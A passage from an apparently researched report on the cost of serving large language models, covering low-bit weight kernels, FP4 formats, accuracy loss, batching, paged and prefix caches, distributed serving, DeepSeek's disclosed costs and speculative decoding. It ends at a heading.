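Real kernels lose the advantage at smaller batch sizes, partly because converting the weights takes time. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) found that the advantage shrinks at a batch of 64 and disappears by 256. At 64, the LMDeploy kernel only matched ordinary 16-bit multiplication, and Marlin was up to 20% slower. The kernel in *MatGPTQ* (2026) became slower than 16-bit at a batch of around 32. Cheap, high-volume serving depends on large batches, so weight-only kernels help most where tokens are already expensive, such as on a personal computer or in a service that charges for faster output.

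However, smaller weights leave more memory for caches, which a test of one kernel doesn't capture. If each conversation needs a 0.4 GB cache, an H100 with 80 GB of memory has room for 50 conversations alongside 60 GB of weights, and 162 alongside 15 GB. Even if the 4-bit kernel were no faster than the 16-bit one at that batch size, total output would roughly double, from about 2,100 to 4,350 tokens a second, while each user's speed would fall from 42 to 27 tokens a second.

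### FP8 and FP4 arithmetic

Newer chips can also multiply in fewer bits if both the weights and the activations are in the low-precision format. The H100 does 8-bit floating-point (FP8) operations at twice its 16-bit rate. The B200 adds 4-bit floating point (FP4), at about 9,000 trillion operations a second, roughly four times its 16-bit rate. With FP4, reading and arithmetic both take about a quarter of the time they take at 16 bits, so the ideal gain is close to fourfold at any batch size.

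A 4-bit floating-point number can take only eight sizes, positive or negative: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To cover a realistic range, 4-bit formats give each small block of numbers its own scale. Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.06. Dividing by a scale of 0.01 turns it into 6, and turns a neighbour of 0.023 into 2.3, which is rounded to 2 and so represents 0.02. If the block also contained an outlier of 0.6, the scale would have to be 0.1, and the neighbour would become 0.23 and round to zero. With smaller blocks, an outlier affects fewer numbers. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format has blocks of 16, while the industry standard MXFP4 has blocks of 32. Smaller blocks require storing more scales, and NVFP4 takes up about 4.5 bits per number in all.

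Attention gains much less from low precision than the weight multiplications do, because softmax sits between its two matrix products. In FlashAttention-3, 8-bit arithmetic raised the top speed only from 740 to about 1,200 trillion operations a second. On a B200, the exponentials for a tile already take as long as the 16-bit matrix work, so making the matrix work four times faster leaves the matrix units idle much of the time. *Attn-QAT* (2026) got at most a 1.3-fold speedup over FlashAttention-4 by computing the scores in FP4, and computing the second product in FP4 too made the kernel slower than the 16-bit one. On the B300, which computes exponentials twice as fast, the speedup reached as much as 1.74-fold.

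### How much accuracy is lost

Lowering a model's precision reduces its quality-adjusted cost only if the model can still do the task. The loss in quality varies a great deal with the model and the task.

| Model | Test | 16-bit | NVFP4 | NVFP4 after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K (school maths) | 85.8% | 82.0% | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU (knowledge) | 57.7% | 56.4% | |
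| Qwen3-8B | average of nine tests | 68.6% | | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 79.6% | 62.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | GPQA Diamond (science) | 63.2% | 58.8% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | LiveCodeBench (coding) | 62.2% | 55.4% | 57.9% |

The Llama figures come from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), which used 200 questions per test and five random seeds. The MMLU difference is within the reported margins of error. The Qwen3-8B average comes from *QUASAR* (2026) and is for a model trained to tolerate the format.

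The largest losses in the table are in a small reasoning model. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) found that most of the model's coding loss came from medium and hard problems, and that it still solved nearly all the easy ones. Training the quantized model to imitate the original recovered about a third of the loss in maths and coding, and less in science. The losses are probably large partly because errors can build up over a long chain of reasoning, as *ReSET* (2026) points out. A quick test with short answers could miss this. None of the models in the table has more than about 8 billion weights, so the losses may differ for larger ones.

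An operator could use part of the saving to run a bigger model. In the *1-Bit Wonder* tests with one user at a time, a 4-bit model with 12 billion weights generated text only about 10% more slowly than a 16-bit model with 4 billion. Tripling the number of weights would usually more than make up for the point or two lost to lower precision.

### From a faster kernel to a cheaper answer

A kernel can only speed up its own share of the work. If an operation takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup:

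overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

If attention takes 30% of the time, doubling its speed makes the whole system 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.15), or 1.18, times as fast. Even an infinitely fast attention kernel would make the system only 1.43 times as fast.

The FlashAttention papers show the same effect in training. The first version ran attention up to 7.6 times as fast in GPT-2 and made training three times as fast as popular implementations did. For BERT, an older language model trained on shorter texts, training was only 15% faster than the existing speed record, which was a much stronger baseline. FlashAttention-2 doubled the speed of attention compared with the first version, but made training at most 1.3 times as fast. Amdahl's law predicts that speedup if attention had taken about 46% of the training time.

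In serving, attention's share of the arithmetic depends mostly on prompt length. Suppose the 30-billion-weight model has 60 layers with 48 heads each, and every token attends to all earlier ones. Attention then accounts for about 4% of the arithmetic in prefill for a 3,500-token prompt and 55% for a 100,000-token prompt. Doubling attention's speed would make prefill 1.02 times as fast for the shorter prompt and 1.38 times as fast for the longer one. Many newer models limit how much each token attends to, which lowers these shares.

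In the earlier H100 example, with 64 users and 8-bit weights, each request takes 0.364 seconds of GPU time, of which prefill takes 0.105, reading the weights 0.140 and reading the caches 0.119. The table compares the effects of some changes on a whole request, assuming that everything else runs at the hardware's limits.

| Change | GPU time before | GPU time after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace standard attention with a fused kernel | 0.448 s | 0.364 s | 1.23× |
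| Make the fused kernel twice as fast in prefill | 0.364 s | 0.362 s | 1.01× |
| Store weights in 4 bits, compute in 8 | 0.364 s | 0.294 s | 1.24× |
| Store caches in half as many bits | 0.364 s | 0.305 s | 1.20× |
| Shrink both weights and caches | 0.364 s | 0.235 s | 1.55× |

The second row shows the kind of gain a new FlashAttention version brings on a short prompt, which hardly changes the total cost. The first row understates the value of fusion for long prompts. Without fusion, the attention scores of a single head would take up 20 GB at 100,000 tokens.

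The third row also assumes that the kernel does not convert the 4-bit weights to 16 bits. If it did, as Marlin does, prefill would run at the 16-bit rate and take twice as long. The request would then take about 0.40 seconds, 10% more than with plain 8-bit weights. A kernel that is four times faster at small batches can therefore still raise the cost per request.

### Launch overhead and TileRT

When a GPU serves a single user, it can spend more time starting and synchronising kernels than reading weights. Most serving systems reduce this overhead with CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of kernel launches so the GPU can replay it with a single command. But the kernels remain separate, and each starts with empty on-chip memory.

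TileRT uses a persistent kernel, which runs continuously and lets data stay on the chip from one operation to the next. Some of the kernel's threads load data while others compute or communicate. For GLM-5.1, TileRT also divides work among the eight GPUs, with one selecting which earlier tokens to attend to and the other seven computing the attention.

In August 2026, Shan and colleagues compared TileRT with the fastest conventional results for GLM-5 in the same 8-bit format. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, TileRT delivered 340 tokens a second to a single user, three times the conventional system's 113.6. With 1,000-token prompts, it delivered 494 tokens a second, 3.6 times the conventional rate. In the 8,000-token comparison, the conventional system ran on a newer chip, the B300, and used speculative decoding. When that system could use 4-bit numbers, TileRT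 was 1.9 times as fast.

Adding a model to TileRT takes considerable engineering work, since a change to the attention mechanism can invalidate much of the compiled schedule. TileRT supports only a few models so far. Xiaomi and the Chinese AI company Z.ai already use it for premium high-speed services, and it saves money for customers who want that speed. Shan and colleagues estimate that it is up to 1.9 times as fast as conventional systems at the same cost per output token.

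Removing overhead speeds up a busy server much less than one serving a single user. Reading GLM-5's active weights in 8 bits takes about 0.7 milliseconds on eight B200s, so 2 milliseconds of launch delays would take up most of a single user's step. On a busy server that gives each user 50 tokens a second, a step lasts about 20 milliseconds, and removing the same 2 milliseconds would make it only 1.11 times as fast.

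TileRT doesn't yet achieve even that saving, because it handles one request at a time. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on B200* lists SGLang, a conventional system, at 2,792 tokens a second per GPU and $0.17 per million tokens when each user receives 50 tokens a second. At the same hourly rate, TileRT's 160 tokens a second per GPU would cost about $3 per million.

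## How much do paged caches, batching and distributed serving save?

Serving systems save money mostly by keeping many requests in each batch, which TileRT cannot yet do. Engineers have had to deal with answers of different lengths, wasted cache memory, repeated prompts, and models too large for one machine.

### Continuous batching

Early serving systems finished a whole batch before starting any new requests, so when a short answer was complete, its slot stayed empty until the longest one was done. If four requests need answers of 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens, the batch runs for 1,000 steps and generates only 1,600 tokens, though it has room for 4,000.

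Orca, a serving system published in 2022, instead removes finished requests from the batch and adds waiting ones after every step, a technique now known as continuous batching. In the example, this could raise output 2.5-fold if enough requests were waiting. Output would not increase if all the requests arrived together and their answers had the same length.

Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced vLLM in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*. At similar latency, vLLM handled up to 22 times as many requests per second as FasterTransformer, an older NVIDIA system that they ran with whole-request batches, and up to 8 times as many as a version of Orca that uses continuous batching but wastes memory in much the same way as FasterTransformer. If both maxima come from the same test, continuous batching roughly accounts for a factor of about 2.8 and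 better memory management for a factor of 8.

### Paged caches

Continuous batching keeps a batch full, but cache memory limits the batch's size. Older systems stored each request's KV cache in one contiguous block of memory. Because the length of an answer can't be known in advance, they reserved enough for the longest one allowed, such as 2,048 tokens. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20 to 38% of the cache memory in these systems held actual tokens.

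PagedAttention reduces wasted cache memory by adapting how operating systems manage memory. It divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens and gives a request another block only when it needs one, so each request wastes at most 15 tokens' worth of space. The blocks can lie anywhere in memory, and a table records where each one is.

We can calculate the saving for one of their test set-ups, a model with 13 billion weights on an A100 with 40 GB of memory. The weights take 26 GB and the cache gets 12 GB, enough for about 15,700 tokens at 0.8 MB each. We assume that each request holds 500 tokens on average, the GPU reads 1.55 terabytes per second, and it costs an illustrative $1 an hour.

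| | Reserving 2,048 tokens | Paged |
|---|---|---|
| Space per request | 2,048 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Requests in the batch | 7 | 30 |
| Data read per step | 28.8 GB | 38.0 GB |
| Tokens per second for each user | 54 | 41 |
| Tokens per second in total | 380 | 1,220 |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.73 | $0.23 |

The batch is more than four times as large, but the cost falls only to about a third because the GPU has to read more caches at each step.

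Orca's code was not public, so Kwon and colleagues wrote three versions of it to compare with vLLM. On conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, vLLM sustained 2.7 to 8 times the request rate of the version that always reserves memory for 2,048 tokens. The gain was 1.7 to 2.7 times over a version given the length of each answer in advance, which is impossible in real use. Their paper's headline figure is two to four times.

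The gain was smaller for a 175-billion-weight model with short requests. Its eight GPUs had 264 GB left for caches, so even the systems that wasted memory could form batches so large that arithmetic speed limited them.

Paging makes the attention kernel slower, because the kernel has to look up where each block is. Kwon and colleagues measured a slowdown of 20 to 26% compared with FasterTransformer's kernel. *vAttention* (Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) found that the paged version of FlashAttention-2 was up to 37% slower in prefill and up to 12% slower in decode. Serving still became cheaper, because the larger batch more than made up for the slower kernel.

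A provider can make this saving only once, and vLLM has been public since 2023, so paging probably explains little of the fall in prices since 2025. Paging also matters less for models with smaller caches. By Patel and colleagues' figures, DeepSeek R1 needs about 0.06 MB of cache per token, less than a tenth as much as the 13-billion-weight model, although it has 50 times as many weights.

### Prefix caching

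Paging also lets requests share cache blocks. When Kwon and colleagues put the same 341-token instruction at the start of every request, vLLM reached 3.6 times the throughput of a version of Orca that was given the answer lengths in advance. With an 80-token instruction, it reached 1.7 times.

Prefix caching extends this sharing to requests that arrive at different times. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if a new request begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one, the serving system can load the stored cache for those tokens and run prefill only on the rest. A change near the start of the prompt makes the cached keys and values after it unusable.

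Coding agents benefit most, because they resend the whole conversation at every step. A 30-step session might start with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step might generate 400 tokens and get back 1,600 from a tool such as a test or file search. The prompt would then grow by 2,000 tokens a step and reach 78,000 at the last one.

Over the session, the agent sends 1.47 million input tokens. Without prefix caching, the GPU processes all of them. With it, the GPU processes each token once, or 78,000 in all, which is 19 times fewer. The hit rate, the share of input tokens that come from the cache, is 94.7%. That is close to the 92.6% in an illustrative 20-request session in SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology*.

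Total GPU time falls by much less than 19-fold. On the H100 and 30-billion-weight model from the earlier examples, prefill takes about 74 seconds without prefix caching and 5 seconds with it. If ten such conversations share the GPU, decode takes another 28 seconds in both cases, because each new token still requires reading a cache of several gigabytes. The total therefore falls from 102 to 33 seconds, or about threefold.

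At Claude Opus 5's list prices, the same session would cost $7.65 if all input were charged at the full rate. With the cache-read discount, it costs $1.39, ignoring any surcharge for storing the cache.

### Share of tokens and share of spending

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public data on how agents use caches. It covers 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for their own work. The table compares the sessions' totals, valued at list prices, with the 30-step example.

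| | Example, share of tokens | Example, share of spending | Zhu and colleagues, share of tokens | Zhu and colleagues, share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 93.9% | 50% | 95.4% | 59.5% |
| New input | 5.3% | 28% | 4.2% | 29.2% |
| Output | 0.8% | 22% | 0.3% | 11.2% |

Woolf's figure of 96 to 99% for cache reads therefore matches their share of tokens but not their share of spending. A price cut like the one for Fable 5.1's cache reads would lower these developers' bill by about 45%. Caching itself saves far more, because providers charged about a tenth of the input price for cache reads. Without that discount, the bill would have been roughly six times as high.

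*AgentX*, a benchmark by Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), tests serving systems on this kind of traffic. They built it from 393 of SemiAnalysis' own Claude Code sessions, replacing the text with synthetic tokens but preserving which parts repeat. The benchmark replays the sessions with the original pauses for tool use. The median request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens.

SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports a theoretical median hit rate of 99.2%, which a server would achieve if it never discarded a cache. vLLM (2026) gives an overall rate of "above 96%" for the same benchmark. The two figures probably differ because a few requests with long new prompts pull the average below the median.

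Real servers come fairly close. When Quilici and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300 GPUs with 384 agents at once, about 92% of input tokens came from a cache. But the server must still process the tokens that miss the cache. A 142,000-token request needs about 1,100 tokens of prefill at a hit rate of 99.2% and about 10,800 at 92.4%, almost ten times as many.

Agentic traffic also inflates throughput figures. vLLM reports 83,000 tokens a second per GPU for DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX, but that includes cached tokens. If output makes up about 0.3% of the total, as it does in Zhu and colleagues' data, each GPU generates only about 250 to 300 tokens a second. vLLM also reports a 106-fold cost advantage over Claude Opus 5, but that figure compares vLLM's own hardware cost at full load with Anthropic's list price for a different model, so it is weak evidence of how much vLLM's engineering saves.

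### Keeping the cache until the next request

An agent's cache is useful only if it is still there when the next request arrives. *TokTier* (2026) calculates from Zhu and colleagues' data that the cache supplied 96% of a step's input after a pause of less than a minute, 70% after 5 to 15 minutes, and 17% after more than an hour. Most long pauses happen while the agent waits for a person. The hit rate was 84.4% after a new user message, compared with 97.5% after a tool result.

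Keeping caches longer takes up memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate what would happen if a provider deleted every cache after a fixed time:

| Cache kept for | Hit rate | Waiting caches, relative to those in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 85.4% | 0.7× |
| 5 minutes | about 94% | 1.9× |
| 1 hour | 98.6% | 5.1× |

They calculate that keeping caches through every pause while a user thinks would save customers at most 12.8% of their bill at list prices.

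Serving systems can also move idle caches from the GPU to the server's ordinary memory, which is slower but much larger. Quilici and colleagues describe a test in which reloading a 32,000-token cache took 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took about 2.5 seconds. For DeepSeek V4 on vLLM, storing caches this way raised output by 82% compared with recomputing those that no longer fitted on the GPU.

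Flaws in cache software can be very expensive. ATOM, AMD's serving system, at first found most of the matching caches but discarded them because it had not saved a small piece of data needed to resume from them. Fixing this raised its hit rate on the same sessions from 5.6% to 96.45%.

### Separate pools for prefill and decode

Prefill interrupts decode when both run on the same GPU. A 100,000-token prompt can occupy the GPU for seconds while other users wait for their next token. Serving systems reduce the delay by splitting long prompts into chunks, but prefill and decode still compete for the same GPUs.

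Disaggregated serving runs prefill and decode on separate pools of GPUs. A prefill GPU processes the prompt and sends the cache over the network to a decode GPU, which generates the answer. Engineers can choose the batch size and how to split the model across GPUs separately for each phase. The main drawback is having to transfer the cache, which for DeepSeek R1 is about 500 MB for an 8,192-token prompt.

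The operator also has to choose the ratio of prefill to decode GPUs to suit the traffic. In the earlier H100 example, a request with a 3,500-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer takes 0.105 seconds of prefill and 0.259 seconds of decode, so two prefill GPUs can supply about five decode GPUs. If the operator buys equal numbers, the prefill GPUs are idle about 60% of the time, and output per GPU is nearly 30% lower than with the right ratio. If prefix caching then removes 90% of the prefill, one prefill GPU can supply about 25 decode GPUs.

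### Spreading a model's experts over many GPUs

Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only a small part of the weights. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights, most of them in groups called experts. Each expert layer has 256 experts, and a small part of the model called the router picks eight of them for each token. This reduces the arithmetic but makes batching less effective. In a batch of 64 tokens, the GPU reads each expert's weights to process only two tokens on average.

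Expert parallelism places different experts on different GPUs and sends each token to the GPUs that hold its experts. On a server with eight GPUs, each GPU holds 32 experts per layer. If each GPU handles 64 requests, the batch is 512 tokens and each expert gets 16. Wide expert parallelism spreads the model over more machines. With 64 GPUs, each holds four experts per layer, the batch grows to 4,096 tokens, and each expert gets 128. Each time a GPU reads an expert's weights, it can then use them for eight times as many tokens.

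Spreading the experts across more GPUs also frees memory on each one. In an 8-bit format, R1's experts take up about 80 GB per GPU when eight GPUs share them, and about 10 GB when 64 do. The freed memory can hold caches, which allows larger batches.

The GPUs have to exchange data twice at each expert layer, once to send tokens to the experts and once to return the results. Placing experts on different GPUs works less well for small batches, because some GPUs get several tokens and others get none. In Patel and colleagues' tests of R1 on a single server, dividing every weight matrix evenly among the GPUs was faster for batches of up to 16.

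### Where distributed serving helped and where it didn't

Patel and colleagues compared single-server results for DeepSeek R1 with results for separate pools, which often also used wide expert parallelism. On NVIDIA's hardware, the distributed systems produced more total tokens per GPU at almost every interactivity level. On ordinary B200 servers, the advantage was in the middle of the interactivity range. At the fast end, batches are small and spreading the experts widely helps little.

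Their charts for output tokens divide a distributed system's output by its number of decode GPUs, leaving out the prefill GPUs. This makes the distributed system look better than it is compared with a single server, whose GPUs do both prefill and decode. The results for total tokens are a fairer comparison.

On AMD's MI355X, separate pools beat a single server only at low interactivity with large batches. At higher interactivity, combining separate pools with 4-bit arithmetic made the system slower than one server. AMD and SemiAnalysis had both modelled the hardware and predicted that the combination would be faster. Patel and colleagues attribute the slowdown to kernels and communication software that AMD had not optimised for this combination. With 8-bit numbers, AMD's distributed system was competitive with NVIDIA's B200 when both ran the SGLang serving software.

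Six months later, Quilici and colleagues found that two pools of eight MI355X GPUs still performed only slightly better than a single server at high throughput on AgentX, and worse for low-latency service. The wait for the first token also rose sharply. A provider can't assume that distributed serving will save money on a given chip until someone has written good software for it.

### DeepSeek's account of its own serving system

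In February 2025, DeepSeek published figures for a full day of its V3 and R1 services, something AI companies rarely do. It served both models on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. According to Zhidongxi (2025), DeepSeek used expert parallelism across servers to enlarge its batches and overlapped communication with computation.

Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* repeats the main figures. In 24 hours, the services processed 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them from a disk cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second. An eight-GPU server handled about 73,700 input tokens a second during prefill, counting cached tokens, or 14,800 output tokens a second during decode.

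These rates are consistent with separate pools of servers for input and output. The day's input would keep about 95 servers busy at 73,700 tokens a second each, and its output would keep about 131 busy at 14,800. The total, about 227, is close to the average of 226.75 servers that DeepSeek reported using.

Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) puts DeepSeek's daily serving cost at $87,072, assuming GPUs rent for $2 per hour. At the reported throughput, this is about $0.30 per million output tokens and $0.06 per million input tokens. The output figure is about a tenth of the ceiling that Patel and colleagues estimated for Crusoe's R1 service, although Crusoe's users got their tokens about 70% faster.

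At R1's list prices, the day's tokens would have brought in $562,027. DeepSeek expressed this as a profit of 545% of cost, which is a gross margin of 85%. Actual revenue was much lower, though DeepSeek did not publish the figure. Zhidongxi attributes the gap to V3's lower prices, night-time discounts, and free use of the website and app. DeepSeek needed only 15.5% of the theoretical revenue to cover the cost of the GPUs, but that excludes staff, research and training.

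DeepSeek's disclosure is good evidence that serving a large model was already cheap in early 2025, even without the newest chips. It doesn't show how much of that came from the serving system, because DeepSeek gave no figures for the same models without that system.

### Uneven load and idle machines

A distributed system runs at the speed of its busiest GPU, because at each expert layer every GPU has to wait until all of them have exchanged their tokens. If one GPU has 50% more work than average, each step takes 50% longer, and the others spend much of that time waiting.

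Scheduling can make a large difference to throughput. By default, vLLM processes prompts in order of arrival, so one long prompt can hold up many short requests. In the vLLM team's tests, limiting each prompt to 512 tokens per step raised the total throughput of DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300s by up to 93%, but answers to the long prompts took longer to start. Quilici and colleagues report an SGLang test in which forcing some decoding between prefills raised output by 141%, but the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds. Both gains are relative to settings that suited agents badly, so a well-tuned service would gain less.

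Prefix caching makes load balancing harder, because the GPU with the shortest queue may not hold the right cache. In one test of MiniMax M3, each GPU kept its own caches and requests often went to the wrong GPU, so the cache hit rate was 28.8%, although 96% was possible. Routers can send each session back to the GPU that holds its cache, but then a few busy sessions may overload that GPU.

Demand also changes over the day. DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers, 82% of its peak of 278. Its cost figure covers only the servers in use. Renting all 278 for the whole day would have cost $106,752, or 23% more, although other work on the spare servers could have offset the difference. A night discount can reduce this waste by moving some demand into the quiet hours.

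## How much does speculative decoding save?

Ordinary decoding produces one token per user each time the GPU reads the weights, however well the serving system manages its batches and caches. Speculative decoding produces several by having a small draft model guess the next few tokens and the main model check all the guesses in a single pass, much as it processes a prompt in prefill. As long as memory reads limit speed, the extra arithmetic adds almost no time.

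### The accept-or-reject rule

For each drafted token, the system compares the probability that the main model gives it (p) with the probability that the draft model gave it (q). It works from left to right:

1. It keeps the token if p is at least as large as q. Otherwise it keeps the token with probability p ÷ q.
2. At the first rejection, it discards that token and everything after it. It draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to p − q, counting only the tokens for which p is larger.
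3. If it keeps every drafted token, it draws one more from the main model's probabilities for the next position, which the same pass has already computed.

This gives exactly the main model's probabilities, however bad the draft model is. Suppose there are only three possible next words:

| Next word | Draft model | Main model | Drafted and kept | Drawn after a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
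| tea | 60% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| milk | 30% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| coffee | 10% | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The system keeps 80% of the drafts here and replaces the other 20% with "coffee", the only word the draft model proposes too rarely.

The name comes from *Speculative Decoding* (2022), which applied the idea to sequence-to-sequence models. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced the rule above and made an 11-billion-weight model two to three times as fast. A few months later, *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) reported a large speedup for the 70-billion-weight Chinchilla model and presented the method as a way to reduce latency at small batch sizes.

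### Tokens per pass

If each drafted token has the same chance a of acceptance, and the draft has k tokens, the expected number of tokens per pass is

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

If each drafted token has an acceptance probability of a = 0.8 and the draft model proposes k = 4 tokens at a time, the large model produces an average of 3.36 tokens per pass. Each additional drafted token adds less than the one before, and at this acceptance rate the average stays below five tokens per pass however long the draft is.

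Drafting also takes time. If each of the k draft tokens takes a fraction c of the time of a main-model pass, the speedup is the expected number of tokens per pass divided by 1 + kc. With k = 4 and c = 0.05, the expected 3.36 tokens per pass give a speedup of 2.8.

A separate draft model can take far more time than that. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several methods in vLLM on H100s. It puts c at about 0.125 for a 1-billion-weight model drafting for a 70-billion-weight one, and at about 0.375 for a 0.6-billion-weight model drafting for an 8-billion-weight one. These values would cut the speedup in the example to 2.2 and 1.3. In the paper's maths test, the smaller main model did gain much less than the larger one, even though it accepted more of the drafted tokens (81% against 75%).

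### Why the gain shrinks in large batches

The formula assumes that checking five tokens takes no longer than generating one. But the main model does the arithmetic for all five and delivers only 3.36 on average, so each delivered token takes about 1.5 times as much arithmetic as in ordinary decoding. The extra arithmetic adds time once the GPU has no spare arithmetic capacity.

The table again uses the H100 and the 30-billion-weight model in 8 bits. It leaves out caches and prefill, and assumes that drafting four tokens adds 20% to the time of an ordinary step.

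| Batch | Ordinary step | Step with speculation | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 ms | 10.7 ms | 2.8× |
| 64 | 9.0 ms | 11.4 ms | 2.6× |
| 128 | 9.0 ms | 21.0 ms | 1.4× |
| 256 | 9.0 ms | 40.2 ms | 0.7× |
| 512 | 15.4 ms | 79.9 ms | 0.6× |

At a batch size of 256, speculation makes tokens more expensive. Cache reads make speculation more favorable, because one read of a user's cache also serves all five tokens. In the earlier example with 64 users, reading weights and caches takes 16.6 milliseconds and the arithmetic for checking takes 9.6 milliseconds, so decode still becomes 2.8 times as fast. Prefill doesn't speed up, so the GPU time for a whole request falls by a smaller proportion, from 0.364 to about 0.198 seconds, which cuts the request's cost by 46%.

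Many published speedups come from tests with a single request, where tokens are already expensive. Speculative decoding would lower the single user's cost from $4.98 to about $1.78 per million tokens. Batching 64 users lowers the cost to 8 cents per million tokens without speculation.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, the speedup from one method, EAGLE, on school maths problems fell from 1.73 times to 1.21 times as the batch size grew from 1 to 128. Some systems draft a tree of alternatives, which raises the chance that one branch is right but gives the main model more tokens to check. A tree of 21 tokens was the fastest option for one user. At a batch size of 64, it was slower than not speculating on every task in the comparison, while a chain of three tokens still helped.

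Patel and colleagues point out that checking a draft can mean reading more weights in a mixture-of-experts model, because different tokens use different experts. If DeepSeek R1's router picked experts at random, five tokens would need about 38 of the 256 in each layer, compared with eight for one token. For a single user, the extra reading would undo much of the saving. A batch of 64 tokens would already need about 222 experts without speculative decoding, so checking drafts would add little reading.

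### Cheaper and better drafts

The newer methods avoid a separate draft model. EAGLE adds a small trained layer that drafts from the main model's internal state. In Liu and colleagues' tests with one user at a time, drafting with EAGLE took 12 to 20% of the running time, compared with 47% for the separate model that drafted for Qwen3-8B. Multi-token prediction (MTP) is similar, but developers train the extra layers together with the main model.

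Later tokens in a draft tend to be accepted less often. GLM-4.5-Air accepted 92% of the tokens drafted first but only 38% of those drafted third, and it ran 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast on science questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that acceptance falls because the public release contains only the first multi-token prediction (MTP) layer, which the system has to reuse for later positions.

Acceptance also depends on the text, since code and maths are easier to guess than conversation. Code edits repeat much of the prompt, so copying matching phrases from it can be faster than using a trained drafter such as EAGLE. Where the overlap was high, copying achieved up to twice EAGLE's speedup.

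*Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (Zeng and Zanette, 2026) shows that speculative decoding can still be made faster by drawing the random numbers for the accept-or-reject step before drafting. The system drafts further ahead when a number is low, because it will probably keep the token, and prepares alternatives when the number is high. This raised throughput by up to 24.6%, though that maximum comes from a slow research implementation. In SGLang and vLLM, with one request at a time, the gain was 5 to 21% over methods that were already about 2 to 3 times as fast as ordinary decoding.

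### The 21-fold saving on GB300

Patel and colleagues report that MTP cut the cost of running DeepSeek R1 from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens, a 21-fold saving from software alone. They ran the model in a 4-bit format on NVIDIA's GB300 rack, at 150 tokens a second per user.

It is a real result at an unusual operating point. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Speculative decoding* compares the same chip and model at three speeds, with shorter prompts:

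| Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second per GPU, without MTP | With MTP | Cost per million, without MTP | With MTP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 6,821 | 13,357 | $0.094 | $0.048 | 2× |
| 98 | 560 | 8,316 | $1.14 | $0.077 | 15× |
| 138 | 180 | 3,821 | $3.56 | $0.17 | 21× |

To reach 138 tokens a second without MTP, the operator must shrink the batch to about one request per GPU. The system then handles about 8 requests at a time, compared with about 700 with MTP. Most of the 21-fold ratio therefore comes from the larger batches that MTP allows at that speed. Few operators would sell tokens at $3.56 without MTP if they could offer a slower service for 9 cents.

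The gain from MTP is much smaller when speeds are compared at equal cost. With MTP, the system produces 3,821 tokens a second per GPU at 138 tokens a second per user. Without it, the system reaches the same output per GPU at somewhere between 59 and 98 tokens a second per user. So MTP generates each user's text 1.4 to 2.3 times as fast for the same money. Where cost rises steeply with speed, that speedup becomes a 21-fold difference in cost.

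Patel and colleagues found that a typical provider serves R1 at around 35 tokens a second per user, so the 59-token row is the closest to normal service. SemiAnalysis has run the same test on other systems, in a GB200 version of *DeepSeek R1 · Speculative decoding*, an 8-bit version for the GB300, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T · Speculative Decoding* and *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Speculative decoding*. At the lowest speed listed for each, the savings are:

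| Model and system | Tokens per second per user | Cost without MTP | Cost with MTP | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, GB300, 4-bit | 59 | $0.094 | $0.048 | 49% |
| R1, GB200, 4-bit | 57 | $0.080 | $0.046 | 43% |
| R1, GB300, 8-bit | 60 | $0.24 | $0.09 | about 63% |
| V4 Pro, GB300, 4-bit | 41 | $0.106 | $0.062 | 42% |
| V4 Pro 0813, GB200, 4-bit | 38 | $0.090 | $0.055 | 40% |

MTP lowers the cost of running V4 Pro on the GB300 by 42%. SemiAnalysis calls this result "71% cheaper", but 71% is how much more the system costs without MTP. The 8-bit result is larger, probably because 60 tokens a second is already fast for that system without MTP.

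So a fair estimate is that speculative decoding saves 40 to 50% for 4-bit serving at ordinary speeds, or a factor of 1.7 to 2. This estimate calls for some caution because acceptance depends on content and these tests use synthetic prompts, though Patel and colleagues found very similar acceptance on a set of real chat questions. Synthetic text would distort the results of SemiAnalysis' agentic benchmark, so that benchmark uses a fixed acceptance length measured on real coding tasks, as SemiAnalysis' *Acceptance length* explains.

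### DeepSeek's scheduler

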